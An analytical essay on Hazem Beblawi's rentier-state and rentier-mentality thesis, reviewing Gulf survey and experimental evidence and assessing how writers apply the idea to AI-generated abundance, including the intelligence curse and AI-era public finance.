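# Beblawi's rentier mentality and the social effects of AI-generated abundance

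## What Beblawi argued in 1987

People with a rentier mentality expect income to come from luck or position, not from work or risk. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi named this outlook in a 1980s essay on the Arab oil states, and scholars of the Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) have argued over it ever since. Some writers on artificial intelligence now borrow the idea because a society in which machines do most of the work might live on AI income roughly as those states live on oil.

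Beblawi's essay claims that unearned income changes what people value, what they have an incentive to do, and how rulers treat them. He does not always distinguish these three claims, and people who use the idea of a rentier mentality often conflate them.

Beblawi knew the region as a banker. He worked at the Industrial Bank of Kuwait from 1980 to 1983, so he was there for the stock market crash that became his most vivid example. He then chaired the Export Development Bank of Egypt, and in 2013–14 he was Egypt's interim prime minister. A version of the essay came out in *Public Finance in the Arab Countries* (1986), his report with the political economist Giacomo Luciani. It became well known a year later as a chapter of *The Rentier State*, which the two edited, and the journal *Arab Studies Quarterly* reprinted it that autumn.

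### Rent and the rentier state

Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) starts from Adam Smith's observation that high wages or profits cause high prices, while high rent results from them. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $5 to produce, including wages and a normal profit, and sells for $30. The owner of the field gets the remaining $25 because buyers are willing to pay $30. David Ricardo applied the same reasoning to mines, and Alfred Marshall described rent as "the income derived from the gift of nature". In the broad sense used here, rent is income from owning or controlling something scarce, as opposed to income from work or risk-taking.

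Beblawi points to a long religious and economic tradition of distrusting people who live on rent, though modern economists see no fault in rent and treat it as a price like any other. In that tradition, the rentier shares in what others produce without helping to produce it, and is the opposite of Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who innovates and takes risks.

On his definition, a rentier state has four features:

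- Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy contains some rent, so this is a matter of judgement, and he sets no threshold.
- The rent is external, meaning that foreigners pay it.
- Only a few people take part in generating the rent. Everyone else distributes it or spends it.
- The government is its main recipient. He presents this as a consequence of the few controlling the source: either they use their economic power to take political power, or the political elite takes the rent from them.

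Why does the rent have to be external? Consider a farming country with a rich landlord class. The landlords may be as idle as you like, but their tenants must grow a crop before anyone can take a share of it. Internal rent moves income from one resident to another, and behind every rentier there has to be somebody productive. External rent has no such requirement, since the people who produced the wealth live abroad. A government with enough of it can pay salaries and buy imports while the domestic economy makes very little. (This condition is awkward for anyone who wants to carry the definition over to AI.)

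Foreign income alone doesn't make a country a rentier state either. Beblawi gives the example of a country that lives on tourism. Its beaches are a gift of nature and its customers are foreigners, but it doesn't qualify if most of the population works to produce the wealth.

The emphasis on external rent comes from the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy, who introduced the concept of the rentier state in a 1970 study of Iran. Mahdavy's definition, as Pobedonostsev quotes it, covers countries that receive "on a regular basis substantial amounts of external rent". In *The Concept of “Rentier States” Revisited*, Beblawi (writing as El Beblawi, 2016) credited Mahdavy with connecting rent to oil money and recognizing that its external source mattered, but complained that the article described Iran and did little to define the concept. Beblawi added the requirement about the few and the many, the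 government as recipient, and the mentality.

The oil states of the 1980s fitted the definition easily. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue and at least 95% of their exports. It accounted for 60 to 80% of gross domestic product (GDP), yet no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average oil worker accounted for roughly 50 to 200 times as much GDP as the average worker in the rest of the economy. Almost nobody would attribute a gap that large to effort or skill. However, Thomas Stauffer argued in the same 1987 volume that conventional accounts overstate the income of these economies, because selling oil is closer to running down an asset than to earning an income.

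### The mentality, and how rent reaches citizens

Beblawi argues that the rentier mentality "embodies a break in the work-reward causation", in which reward depends on "chance or situation" and no longer on work or risk-bearing. In a productive economy, he writes, people see income as the end result of a long and organised process, whereas a rentier sees it as an isolated windfall.

Beblawi's definition covers two possible breaks between work and reward. Working harder may stop bringing in more money, and people may stop expecting it to. Nearly all of his evidence concerns the first. He describes the ways oil money travelled from the treasury to citizens, and he pictures a pyramid of rentiers with the state at the top and each layer living off the one above.

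The oldest of these channels was land. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from notable families to give them a stake in the new state, at prices that, in Beblawi's account, had hardly anything to do with market value. Qatar and the Emirates copied the system within a decade or two. Saudi kings had been giving land away since the 1920s and 1930s, at first relying on royalties from the pilgrimage to Mecca, another external rent. Recipients sometimes sold their plots to developers, but the government usually paid the most.

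Most citizens dealt with the state as an employer. Any citizen without a business or a private job could reasonably hope for a government post, and in most cases got one. Beblawi remarks that although these countries professed free enterprise, only socialist states could match the size of their civil services. Productivity was low, and he says civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

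The law also created incomes for citizens. Foreign companies could sell only through local agents, so each of the great merchant families became attached to a car or truck brand. Most trades and professions were also reserved for nationals, but too few nationals had the skills. Foreigners therefore worked through a *kafil*, or sponsor, a citizen who lent them their name in return for a share of the proceeds. Similarly, when the Kuwaiti government reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, those who didn't want the shares sold their entitlement to other Kuwaitis, with their citizenship certificates as proof. Beblawi concludes that citizenship had become "also, or primarily, a pecuniary relation".

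Oil money also set off speculation in land and shares, which Beblawi calls second-order rent. The extreme case was the Souk al-Manakh, Kuwait's unofficial stock market, which ran on post-dated cheques. For example, a trader could take shares with a cash price of 100 dinars in exchange for a cheque for 200 dinars dated a year ahead. That premium of 100% was within the range of 50 to 200% a year that Beblawi reports. When the cheque fell due, the trader could try to persuade the holder to accept a new, larger one. If the holder refused, the trader could buy other shares with another post-dated cheque, sell them immediately for cash, and pay off the first creditor. In effect, every speculator was issuing money outside the control of the banks, and the system worked as long as everyone kept accepting everyone else's cheques. Young graduates quit their jobs to trade, and companies covered losses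 in their ordinary business with profits from shares. In July 1982 some dealers got nervous and cashed their cheques early, and the market collapsed.

The Souk al-Manakh is weaker evidence of a rentier mentality than it looks. Countries without oil have bubbles too. The Kuwaiti government had also rescued the stock market once already, in 1976–77, so traders had good reason to expect another rescue and to gamble, whatever they thought of hard work. That expectation proved partly right in 1982, when the government refused a general bailout but compensated investors it classed as small, including anyone owed up to 2 million dinars, or about $6.75 million.

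The same doubt applies to the other channels. A graduate who takes an undemanding government job at a good salary may despise idleness and still be making the sensible choice. Beblawi gives good evidence that a well-placed citizen could gain more from position than from production, but his examples don't settle whether people's values changed as a result.

His comparison of citizens with foreign workers is the most relevant to the question. The two groups lived in the same cities, but only citizens had a claim on the rent. Foreigners did much of the productive work and lived on their earnings, so for them the link between work and reward held. They were "part of the labor force but not of the society", and citizens guarded the rent more closely when there was more of it to share. Restrictions on foreigners' careers and political integration were tighter in the rich 1970s than in the leaner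 1960s. The comparison does not establish that the mentality comes from the rent and has little to do with place or culture, because foreign workers had chosen to migrate for wages and could not stay without a job, so they would probably have differed from citizens in any case. Beblawi also weakens the contrast by saying that the rentier economy corrupted the foreigners' work ethic as well.

### Taxes, representation and the allocation state

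The third claim, about rulers, rests on taxation. Beblawi says democracy began with taxpayers who demanded a say in return for their money. Gulf governments levied virtually no taxes, and he argues that their citizens were therefore "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The budget in such a state is only a list of spending promises. Citizens receive schools and hospitals, often good ones, from the same government that gives out contracts and land, and all of it appears to be the ruler's generosity. Beblawi thinks an older tribal custom of buying allegiance made this easier.

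In his chapter in the same volume, Luciani makes a related argument that readers often conflate with Beblawi's. He classifies states by where their money comes from. A production state relies on taxing its own economy, so it needs that economy to grow. An allocation state relies on income from abroad, and its task is to distribute it. Growth at home may be welcome, but the state can survive without it and doesn't need to bargain with taxpayers.

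Luciani's account of the allocation state doesn't depend on people's attitudes. Evidence that Gulf citizens prize hard work as much as people anywhere would leave it unchanged, but would seriously weaken Beblawi's idea of a rentier mentality. Their political arguments differ in the same way, as Beblawi emphasizes what citizens ask for and Luciani emphasizes what the state can safely ignore.

Both versions have difficulty explaining Kuwait, the country that by Beblawi's own account probably brought the distribution of oil wealth to the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) observed that Kuwait should have been becoming more autocratic as its dependence on oil rose, but that its actual politics contradicted this. The appeal to history is also weaker than it seems, because the fact that taxpayers once won parliaments doesn't show that people who pay no tax won't gain representation another way.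 The premise that Gulf states collect little tax still holds. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, Daoud puts Gulf taxes at under 5% of GDP, even after several states introduced a value-added tax, compared with about 25% in advanced economies.

### Arab states without oil

Beblawi ends by claiming that the outlook had spread to the whole Arab world. Egypt, Syria, Jordan and others had external rents of their own. Superpowers and oil states gave them aid because of their location, and other rents came from Suez Canal tolls, pipeline royalties and money sent home by migrants in the Gulf. He estimates that such sources made up about 45% of Egypt's GDP and calls these countries semi-rentier states. Each source, he says, created its own middlemen, such as brokers who arranged jobs in the Gulf, dealers who changed the migrants' money, and consultants who wrote proposals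 for American aid.

This is the loosest part of the essay. The 45% includes spending by tourists, though Beblawi said earlier that tourism doesn't make a rentier state where most people work for the wealth. It also includes remittances, which he concedes migrants earn by effort. A family whose son sends money from a building site in Riyadh has little reason to conclude that income doesn't depend on work, even if remittances may look like aid from the receiving country's side. Daoud has since applied the definition more strictly, checking whether each income is external, takes little work and goes mainly to the government. Aid and canal fees meet all three criteria, as does Egypt's $35 billion sale of coastal land to an Abu Dhabi-led group in 2024.

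### An assumption without a test

Beblawi's wording is more careful than the idea's later reputation suggests. He says his choice of concept rests on "the assumption that such an economy creates a specific mentality", and he calls the stereotype of the pure rentier a caricature, citing Marshall's remark that nearly all income contains some return on effort. He did not survey anyone or compare attitudes before and after the oil boom. By the last page, though, he drops his caution and writes of "a serious blow to the ethics of work" across the region.

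Thirty years later, El Beblawi still introduced the break between work and reward as a "basic assumption". He did add a second kind of rentier, the financier who collects large rewards while exposing everybody else to risk. This financier is aggressive and overconfident, while the oil rentier is idle, so El Beblawi in effect concedes that rent need not make people passive. He also tried to explain the general dislike of rent by the second law of thermodynamics, reasoning that order always requires energy and production therefore always requires effort. This argument is about why rent offends people, and is not evidence of how rent changes them.

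Testing Beblawi's rentier mentality hypothesis required asking Gulf citizens what they think about work, separately from observing which jobs they take. As late as 2020, the political scientist Steffen Hertog wrote in *The rentier mentality, 30 years on* that the hypothesis had "hardly been empirically tested".

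## What surveys and experiments in the Gulf show

Hertog tested Beblawi's hypothesis against a range of Gulf surveys, including a previously unpublished one on Saudi citizens' attitudes to work. If rent has the effects Beblawi described, Gulf citizens should value hard work less than other people, choose secure state jobs over productive ones, and be politically passive. Many citizens did show rentier attitudes in concrete decisions about their own lives. But a disproportionate share of them also said they favoured hard work, competition and a small state, and they combined an unusually strong interest in politics with high loyalty and confidence in government.

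There are several possible reasons why people express entrepreneurial views but make rentier choices. Oil may have changed their outlook in ways that general questions about hard work are too vague to detect. People may also choose state jobs simply because they are better than the alternatives. Hertog suggests that Gulf governments have adapted since the 1980s, using "social engineering" to instil pro-business and patriotic beliefs that people hold only in the abstract.

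### Belief in hard work

People in dozens of countries answer the same questions in the World Values Survey, so it gives some idea of whether Arab answers are unusual. In *Debunking Myth*, Diwan and Tzannatos (2017) pooled two rounds of the survey, with over 18,000 respondents from 14 Arab countries and more than 100,000 from elsewhere. The Arab countries included four Gulf states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

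One survey question asks people where they stand between the view that hard work usually brings a better life in the long run and the view that success is more a matter of luck and connections. This closely matches Beblawi's definition. On a scale where higher numbers mean more faith in hard work, Arab respondents averaged 7.48, against 6.75 in middle-income countries elsewhere. After adjusting for national income and each person's age, sex, education, income and religiosity, Diwan and Tzannatos still found a gap, but of only 7% of a standard deviation. Oil producers as a group didn't show this greater faith in hard work. Faith in hard work also rose with religious faith, about twice as steeply in Arab countries as in the rest of the world.

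These scores are moderate evidence against the claim that rent changes values. Ten of the 14 countries are outside the Gulf, so the Gulf countries could score lower than the average. In addition, respondents were asked whether hard work pays, and a person can believe that it does without wanting to work hard.

Diwan and Tzannatos do report Gulf results separately for attitudes to markets, which they measure with an index of three questions: whether private or government ownership should grow, whether competition is good, and whether people can get rich only at others' expense. Gulf respondents tended to be less pro-market than other Arabs, which is hard to reconcile with Hertog's finding that Gulf citizens favour competition and a small state. Part of the conflict may come from the index, since someone can welcome competition and still want the government to own the oil company.

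Respondents in the richer Gulf states also scored especially high on an index of wanting money, success and an exciting life. Diwan and Tzannatos suggest that a rentier mentality might explain both results.

But if a stronger wish to earn and a less favourable view of markets both count as signs of a rentier mentality, it is hard to say what answer would be evidence against one. They also note that people in oil-exporting countries outside the Gulf don't share this view of markets, which makes rent a less likely cause of it.

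The evidence for a special attachment to small government is also weak. The working paper version of *Debunking myth* reported that Arab respondents opposed redistribution more than people elsewhere, but the published version describes their opinions as similar to the global average. In the 2019 Arab Youth Survey, as reported by The National, 82% of young people in the Gulf states said it was the government's role to provide jobs for everyone. If Gulf respondents do favor small government, they still seem to accept a large public payroll.

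### The pull of state jobs

The evidence for the prediction about jobs is much stronger. When Gallup polled Saudis between 2013 and 2015, 75% wanted to work in the public sector and 19% in the private sector. In an Arab Youth Survey covered by The National's *Survey shows 70% of GCC youth prefer government jobs*, 70% of young people in the Gulf states preferred the public sector, compared with half across the Middle East. Actual employment matches these preferences. Khan puts the share of employed citizens who work for the government at about 66% in Saudi Arabia and 90% in the Emirates.

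A preference for state jobs is evidence of a rentier mentality only if it is stronger than the jobs' advantages justify, and none of the following findings requires such a mentality. Diwan and Tzannatos point out that Gulf governments still pay much more than private employers. The young people in the Arab Youth Survey thought private firms offered worse pay, benefits and holidays, and 51% said higher wages would attract them to the private sector. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Labor Market Dynamics in Oman*, Troug (2025) recommends narrowing the wage gap and adds that the division between the two sectors has discouraged Omanis from improving their skills.

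Chatham House's *How Can Young Saudi Men Be Brought Into the Private Sector?* describes a survey in which about 200 male undergraduates at Qassim University imagined simultaneous offers from the public and private sectors with the same salary and benefits. Around 75% still preferred the public sector, citing job security. Pay therefore can't fully explain their preference, but jobs with equal pay can still differ in security. In a separate Gallup poll, 71% of Saudis associated stable jobs mostly with the public sector, while 55% associated attractive salaries with the private sector, so many Saudis apparently accept lower pay in exchange for security.

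Is that a rentier attitude? Beblawi's definition mentions risk as well as work, so a strict reader could say yes.

Private jobs in the Gulf are risky for citizens, who have to compete with migrants on much lower wages. *Arab Gulf States* (2014) attributes citizens' job choices to cheap migrant labour and to governments' use of public employment to distribute oil income.

Gallup also put a version of the equal-pay question to over 64,000 people in 22 Arab countries in 2010. Diwan and Tzannatos report that only 25% preferred the private sector "at similar conditions". The share was below 15% in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, but also in Egypt and Yemen, which have far less oil per person. This is evidence against any explanation based on oil wealth, but it isn't decisive, because Beblawi counted Egypt as a semi-rentier state, Gallup didn't ask the question outside the region, and nobody knows how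 respondents interpreted "similar conditions".

According to a report from the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development (2024), young Saudis' marriage prospects depend closely on their careers. A family may find private employment acceptable and still worry that it will hurt a child's prospects, because it assumes that most other families strongly prefer the public sector. Such a norm could outlast the attitudes that created it, because each family would be responding sensibly to what it believes about the others. A survey of personal work ethic would not measure this norm.

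### A workplace that foreigners share

If the rentier mentality comes from a citizen's claim on rent, foreigners in the same offices shouldn't have it. In 2018 Geoffrey Martin, a political scientist, collected 414 responses from Kuwait University, two private universities and two banks. His first question was "Are you lazy?", and 189 people said yes and 218 said no. He also asked whether they ever pretended to work, and 196 said they did at least some of the time, while 210 said they didn't. Non-nationals made up 35% of the sample and gave much the same answers as Kuwaitis.

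Martin objects that scholars apply the idea of a rentier mentality only to nationals and treat foreigners as immune. This is true of much of the literature but a little unfair to Beblawi, who thought the rentier economy damaged foreigners' work ethic too. Martin concludes that the behaviour has cultural roots, but incentives seem to explain his evidence at least as well, because employers rarely fire white-collar staff of any nationality and workloads are very light. One respondent complained that doing the work only allowed colleagues to be lazier.

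The survey is weak evidence because Martin recruited at only a few institutions, most of the foreigners surveyed were middle class, and there was no comparison group outside Kuwait. Some of the supporting figures are also less dramatic than they look. For example, Martin cites 1,084,000 days of sickness or absence in the Kuwaiti government in the first half of 2014, but that is fewer than three days for each of about 400,000 civil servants.

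### A school reform that backfired

Surveys taken at one moment can't separate the effects of outlook from those of incentives, because both differ between the Gulf and elsewhere. The political scientist Calvert Jones studied a case in which a government changed its message to citizens without changing their incentives. Rulers in the United Arab Emirates wanted citizens to stop expecting a job from the state and to create jobs as entrepreneurs "for the nation", and they reformed some public schools with these aims. In *Innovators…for the Nation?*, Jones reports on surveys of 2,001 young Emiratis in 2011 and 2012.

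The method, difference-in-differences, compares the gap between younger and older pupils in reformed schools with the same gap in ordinary schools. In an invented example, 50% of younger pupils and 55% of older ones in ordinary schools believe in a right to a government job, while in reformed schools the figures are 50% and 70%. Support rises with age by 5 points in ordinary schools and 20 points in reformed ones, so the estimated effect of the reform is 15 points. This estimate is valid only if the age gap would have been the same in both types of school without the reform.

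Pupils who went through the reform had stronger national feeling. They also reported "dramatically greater support" for the right to a government job, and were significantly less inclined to start a business. Jones (2017), in *Bedouins into Bourgeois*, argues that nationalism crowded out the attitudes it was supposed to encourage. One possible reason is that a pupil who hears every day that the country needs its citizens may conclude that the country owes them a good job.

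Jones had a similar worry about the Emirates' selective technology schools, where pupils received 500 dirhams a month for attending and expected to become leaders in the nuclear and semiconductor industries. "It might be creating a super-entitled citizen," Jones said in The National's *Study shows which UAE schools have most motivated students*. The schools' managing director disagreed and said Emiratis now had to start at the bottom and work their way up.

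Pupils in both reformed and ordinary schools lived in a rentier state, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of rent. It does bear on Hertog's suggestion about social engineering, because the Emirati campaign taught patriotism but didn't get pupils even to express more enterprising attitudes on a questionnaire. Hertog could reply that the campaigns work on abstract beliefs, whereas Jones asked about government jobs and starting a business. But belief in hard work also scores high well beyond the Gulf, so Gulf campaigns are probably not the main cause. Hertog's suggestion therefore looks stronger for patriotism than for the work ethic.

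### Politics, and citizens without a state job

Hertog's finding of high political interest contradicts the idea that rentiers are apathetic. It counts less against Beblawi's narrower claim that untaxed citizens demand less participation, since people can follow politics closely without demanding a part in it. The high loyalty fits that claim quite well.

Survey answers about rulers in the Gulf call for great caution. *Hydrocarbon Citizens*, a book on how oil has shaped attitudes in the Middle East, draws on surveys, but its reviewer in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* doubts that respondents living with surveillance and harsh repression felt able to speak freely. Al-Rasheed's review of Jones's book criticizes it for overlooking around a hundred educated Emiratis whom the authorities have detained since 2011 for demanding representation and civil freedoms.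 Those detentions make professions of loyalty harder to believe and are direct evidence that some citizens were not passive. Respondents can more safely answer questions about hard work honestly, though they know the official line on that too.

What citizens receive has also become less equal. Hertog (2023), in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*, reports that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the de facto guarantee of a government job that their parents enjoyed. Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates can still afford more public employment. Subsidies don't make up the difference because, as *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030* explains, they favour people with higher incomes, who consume more.

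Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that these outsiders form a new social class with its own political interests. They have to compete with low-cost migrants in a much less attractive private labour market, and Hertog connects the division between insiders and outsiders to unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Some labour organisations that represent outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, whereas citizens in the Gulf that Beblawi described guarded their privileges against foreigners. Ennis finds that Oman's government responds to unrest over unemployment by reserving jobs for nationals, controlling migration and promoting entrepreneurship.

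The outsiders are useful evidence because they share a nationality and a culture with the insiders and differ mainly in their access to rent. Their politics has diverged from the insiders', which suggests that a person's position matters a good deal. This isn't evidence of whether their attitudes to work have diverged too.

### Whether it could happen anywhere

In *Introduction and Overview* (2025), Annika Kropf and Mohamed Ramady defend the idea of a rentier mentality by attributing it to incentives rather than culture. They point out that life in the Gulf before oil was harsh and that nobody could have survived without hard work. They argue that people with considerable rentier income tend to have low motivation to work, and that this mechanism is "likely to work anywhere in the world".

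They also concede that the mentality has been very persistent, despite government policies to change it. They attribute this to the routines that companies and administrations built around it, and to high oil prices between 2002 and 2014, which made the inefficiency affordable. Governments even expanded citizens' privileges after the Arab uprisings of 2011. On this account, behaviour can persist for years after officials start promoting enterprise, without any change in values, because the old incentives remain.

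Incentives explain the Gulf evidence on jobs better than a general loss of respect for work does. It is harder to say whether incentives would have the same effect elsewhere, because researchers cannot observe the Gulf without oil. No attitude surveys exist from before the oil boom, and the oil producers in the World Values Survey differ from other countries in much more than oil.

Kropf and Ramady's account also covers two incentives. Someone with an independent income may work less because they need the money less, while someone who can get a well-paid, undemanding government job has a reason to take it however much they need the money. Most Gulf citizens who receive a share of the rent through public employment have to hold a job to get it, so the surveys are much better evidence of the attraction of those jobs than of what people do when they get money without having to hold a job.

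## How the idea is applied to AI

Writers on AI seldom mention Beblawi, and hardly any discuss the rentier mentality by name. *The AI Resource Curse and Human Devaluation* lists him in passing among the scholars who developed the idea of the rentier state. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) mentions him only in a passage quoted from two political scientists. Most writers instead use the Gulf as an example, either of people who live well whatever they do at work or of governments that don't need their citizens' taxes.

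### Kuwait as a preview of life without work

Selma Khalil, then a student at Wellesley College, compared Kuwait to an automated society in *Downsides to Universal Basic Income?*, published in The Spoke. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Kuwait has no such payment, but Khalil thought it came close because the average citizen "lives well independently of how they work". About 70% of employed Kuwaitis worked for the government, where they had almost no risk of dismissal and were promoted by seniority. Khalil thought this security had damaged the work ethic. She had spent the summer of 2017 designing internships to prepare Kuwaitis for private companies. She concluded that schools should teach people to improve themselves and their society without expecting money for it.

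Bryn Barnard, an artist who taught at an international school in Kuwait for five years, quotes Khalil in *Kuwait* (2026), an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs. He extends her comparison by treating migrants as the robots. Three migrants work for every Kuwaiti, in jobs from street sweeping to management, while citizens hold guaranteed government posts that he says exist mainly to give them state money.

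Barnard worries more about lost skills than lost motivation. Before oil, Kuwaitis were known as master shipbuilders and pearl divers. His pupils were some of the most creative he had taught in any country, but also some of the least dexterous. Some couldn't tie their shoes, which he blames on maids who had always done it for them. Tutors made good money writing pupils' homework, and when a teacher asked for a model volcano, many pupils paid migrant craftsmen to build it. He adds that Kuwait ranks near the bottom of international school tests, and that every year hundreds of students on government scholarships abroad come home within a year.

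Barnard also gives counterexamples. Kuwait has a thriving film and television industry, and the painter Shurooq Amin has shown her work in London and Venice. Fahed Al-Habib studied film in San Francisco on a government scholarship, then gave up state support and worked his way up in Hollywood from editorial assistant to visual effects producer at Marvel Studios. His career fits an explanation based on incentives, since he competed successfully once he had left, but people who choose to leave are probably unusual. Barnard remarks that in a world without work, nobody would have the option to leave.

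This evidence is weak. Barnard taught at one school and doesn't compare his pupils with rich children elsewhere who grew up with servants, so what he reports about shoelaces may be an effect of having maids rather than of oil income. Bad schools could explain the test results. The two essays also aren't independent, because Barnard relies on Khalil's judgement of the work ethic. He calls her a policy analyst, but she wrote her essay as an undergraduate.

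Barnard also makes Kuwait look more like a UBI scheme than it is. He compares typical UBI proposals of $6,000 to $10,000 a year with Kuwait's GDP per head, which he puts at $33,000 to $58,000. GDP per head is the country's output divided by all its residents, including migrants, and nobody receives it as a payment. In the Fair Observer interview *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, he gives almost the same range for the yearly value of citizens' benefits.

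Chan, Bales and two colleagues at Google DeepMind use the Gulf example more carefully in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), which reviews research on people who live without ordinary jobs, such as retirees, and people who could afford to, such as lottery winners. They include Gulf citizens as a test of state-guaranteed employment. Public-sector workers in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with life than private-sector workers, so guaranteed jobs and high wellbeing can evidently go together. Chan and colleagues warn that high pay and light workloads may inflate the result. The comparison also shows only that state jobs are better than the private jobs on offer, not how people would feel if the private jobs disappeared.

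The same review describes the drawbacks of depending on the state. Gulf citizens came to expect wages that made it harder to move them into private jobs. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies, and when people objected, the authorities often responded with repression.

### A more favourable reading

Sami Mahroum (2019), in a commentary for the opinion site Project Syndicate, describes Gulf attitudes that Beblawi might have recognised, but welcomes them. He says Arab societies generally "work to live" and value leisure more than Western Europe, where the Protestant work ethic began. Such attitudes are a poor fit for an economy that has to get more and more out of its workers, but they suit one in which machines do the necessary work. Gulf governments already own natural resources and distribute the surplus, so Mahroum thinks AI could strengthen their social contract.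 Westerners, he argues, would first have to give up their obsession with work and their resentment of free riders.

He adds a practical reason for Gulf enthusiasm about automation. By his figures, the ratio of local to foreign labour is as low as 11% in the Emirates, so machines there would mostly replace foreign workers.

Mahroum offers no data on attitudes. Arab respondents' answers about hard work in the World Values Survey fit poorly with his contrast but don't refute it. He also treats the attitudes as cultural, whereas Beblawi thought that rent produced them. If Mahroum is right about the cause, AI income wouldn't give Germans or Koreans the same outlook, and the Gulf would be a poor basis for forecasting how AI would affect attitudes elsewhere.

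His optimism also depends on a political assumption. In his utopia the state owns the machines and shares out what they make, and he doesn't explain why it would.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that depends on taxing its workforce has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and so pay more tax. If AI could do every job more cheaply, schooling would no longer increase tax revenue, and the government could tax AI companies instead. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than countries with more varied economies.

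They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need soldiers and civil servants, and AI could replace those workers too. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

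This argument doesn't depend on what citizens think about work, so it is closer to Luciani's allocation state than to Beblawi's rentier mentality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) uses rentier states in a similar way, arguing that when a state no longer relies on its citizens' taxes, one of the main drivers of civic participation disappears.

To answer the objection that the Gulf states are generous, Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), which compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterwards. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people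 there still live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. They expect the rulers of an oil state to keep the money for a small circle if nobody threatens them. Rulers spend on the population when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, and oil lets them pay for both soldiers and clinics. Separatist movements don't have this effect, since better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state. In a worldwide comparison, oil states that had faced such a threat to the central government had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that hadn't.

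Drago and Laine doubt that this route would work under AI, because rulers who give in to a threat can return to repression later, and a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones may have no revolt to fear. Eibl and Hertog's account gives some reason to worry less about backsliding. They expect welfare systems to last once they exist, because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. But that protection also depends on the opposition being dangerous. If AI makes revolt hopeless, rulers lose their reason to start paying for welfare and much of their reason to continue.

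The intelligence curse is mainly a forecast about autocracies, and Drago and Laine say that democracy is probably necessary to escape it. Norway had stable democratic institutions before it found oil, and it invested the revenue for its citizens. Other writers use the analogy more loosely. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Saudi Arabia and Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

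### Too much money or none

The warnings from Kuwait and the intelligence curse are both based on oil states, but their predictions are opposite. A rentier mentality needs generous payments that continue long enough to shape people's habits. Drago and Laine predict that the payments will never come, or will stop. People who receive nothing would have many other problems, but easy money would not weaken the link between work and reward for them.

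The remedies also conflict. A government worried about a rentier mentality might pay only people who work or study, but that condition gives officials an excuse to withdraw the payments. Someone who fears the intelligence curse should want payments that are hard for officials to withdraw.

Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. A state might pay generously while it has money or fears unrest, then cut people off later, when they have lost the skills to support themselves. Barnard sees the beginnings of this in Kuwait, which has revoked the citizenship of thousands of people. He interprets the campaign as a way to reduce the number entitled to benefits. This interpretation fits Hertog's finding that young people in several Gulf states have lost the job guarantee their parents had.

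### AI and Beblawi's four features

The relevance of either forecast depends partly on whether an AI-based economy would be a rentier economy. Beblawi defined a rentier economy as one in which rent predominates, foreigners pay the rent, few people take part in generating it, and the government is its main recipient. If AI and robots produce most goods and services with little human work, the third condition holds by assumption, but the other three are much less certain.

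**Foreign payers.** AI income is external only for a country that sells AI abroad. Most countries would be buyers, like oil importers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that foreign oil companies went to governments for access to something in the ground, whereas AI companies approach governments to sell them something, which they present as a resource that any country can grow.

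Beblawi's condition that rent come from abroad may matter less for AI. He excluded internal rent because people at home still have to do the productive work. If machines do it, that reason largely disappears, and a country could live on its own AI income while hardly anyone worked. The source of the rent would still make a political difference. Foreigners who buy oil have no say in how the exporter spends the money, whereas the owners of domestic AI companies live under the government that wants to tax them and can lobby it, fund its opponents or threaten to leave.

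In the Gulf, oil money went first to the government and then to citizens, whereas AI income goes first to companies and their shareholders. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, derives how productive AI would have to be for its profits to finance a UBI without new taxes or new jobs. But large profits don't reach citizens unless the state has some claim on them.

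Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine what that claim could be. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, and they show how quickly this source could dry up. Let α be the share of output that goes to capital, and ε a measure of how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

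(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the maximum falls from 50% of output when capital gets a third of output, roughly its share today, to about 9.5% when capital gets 90%.

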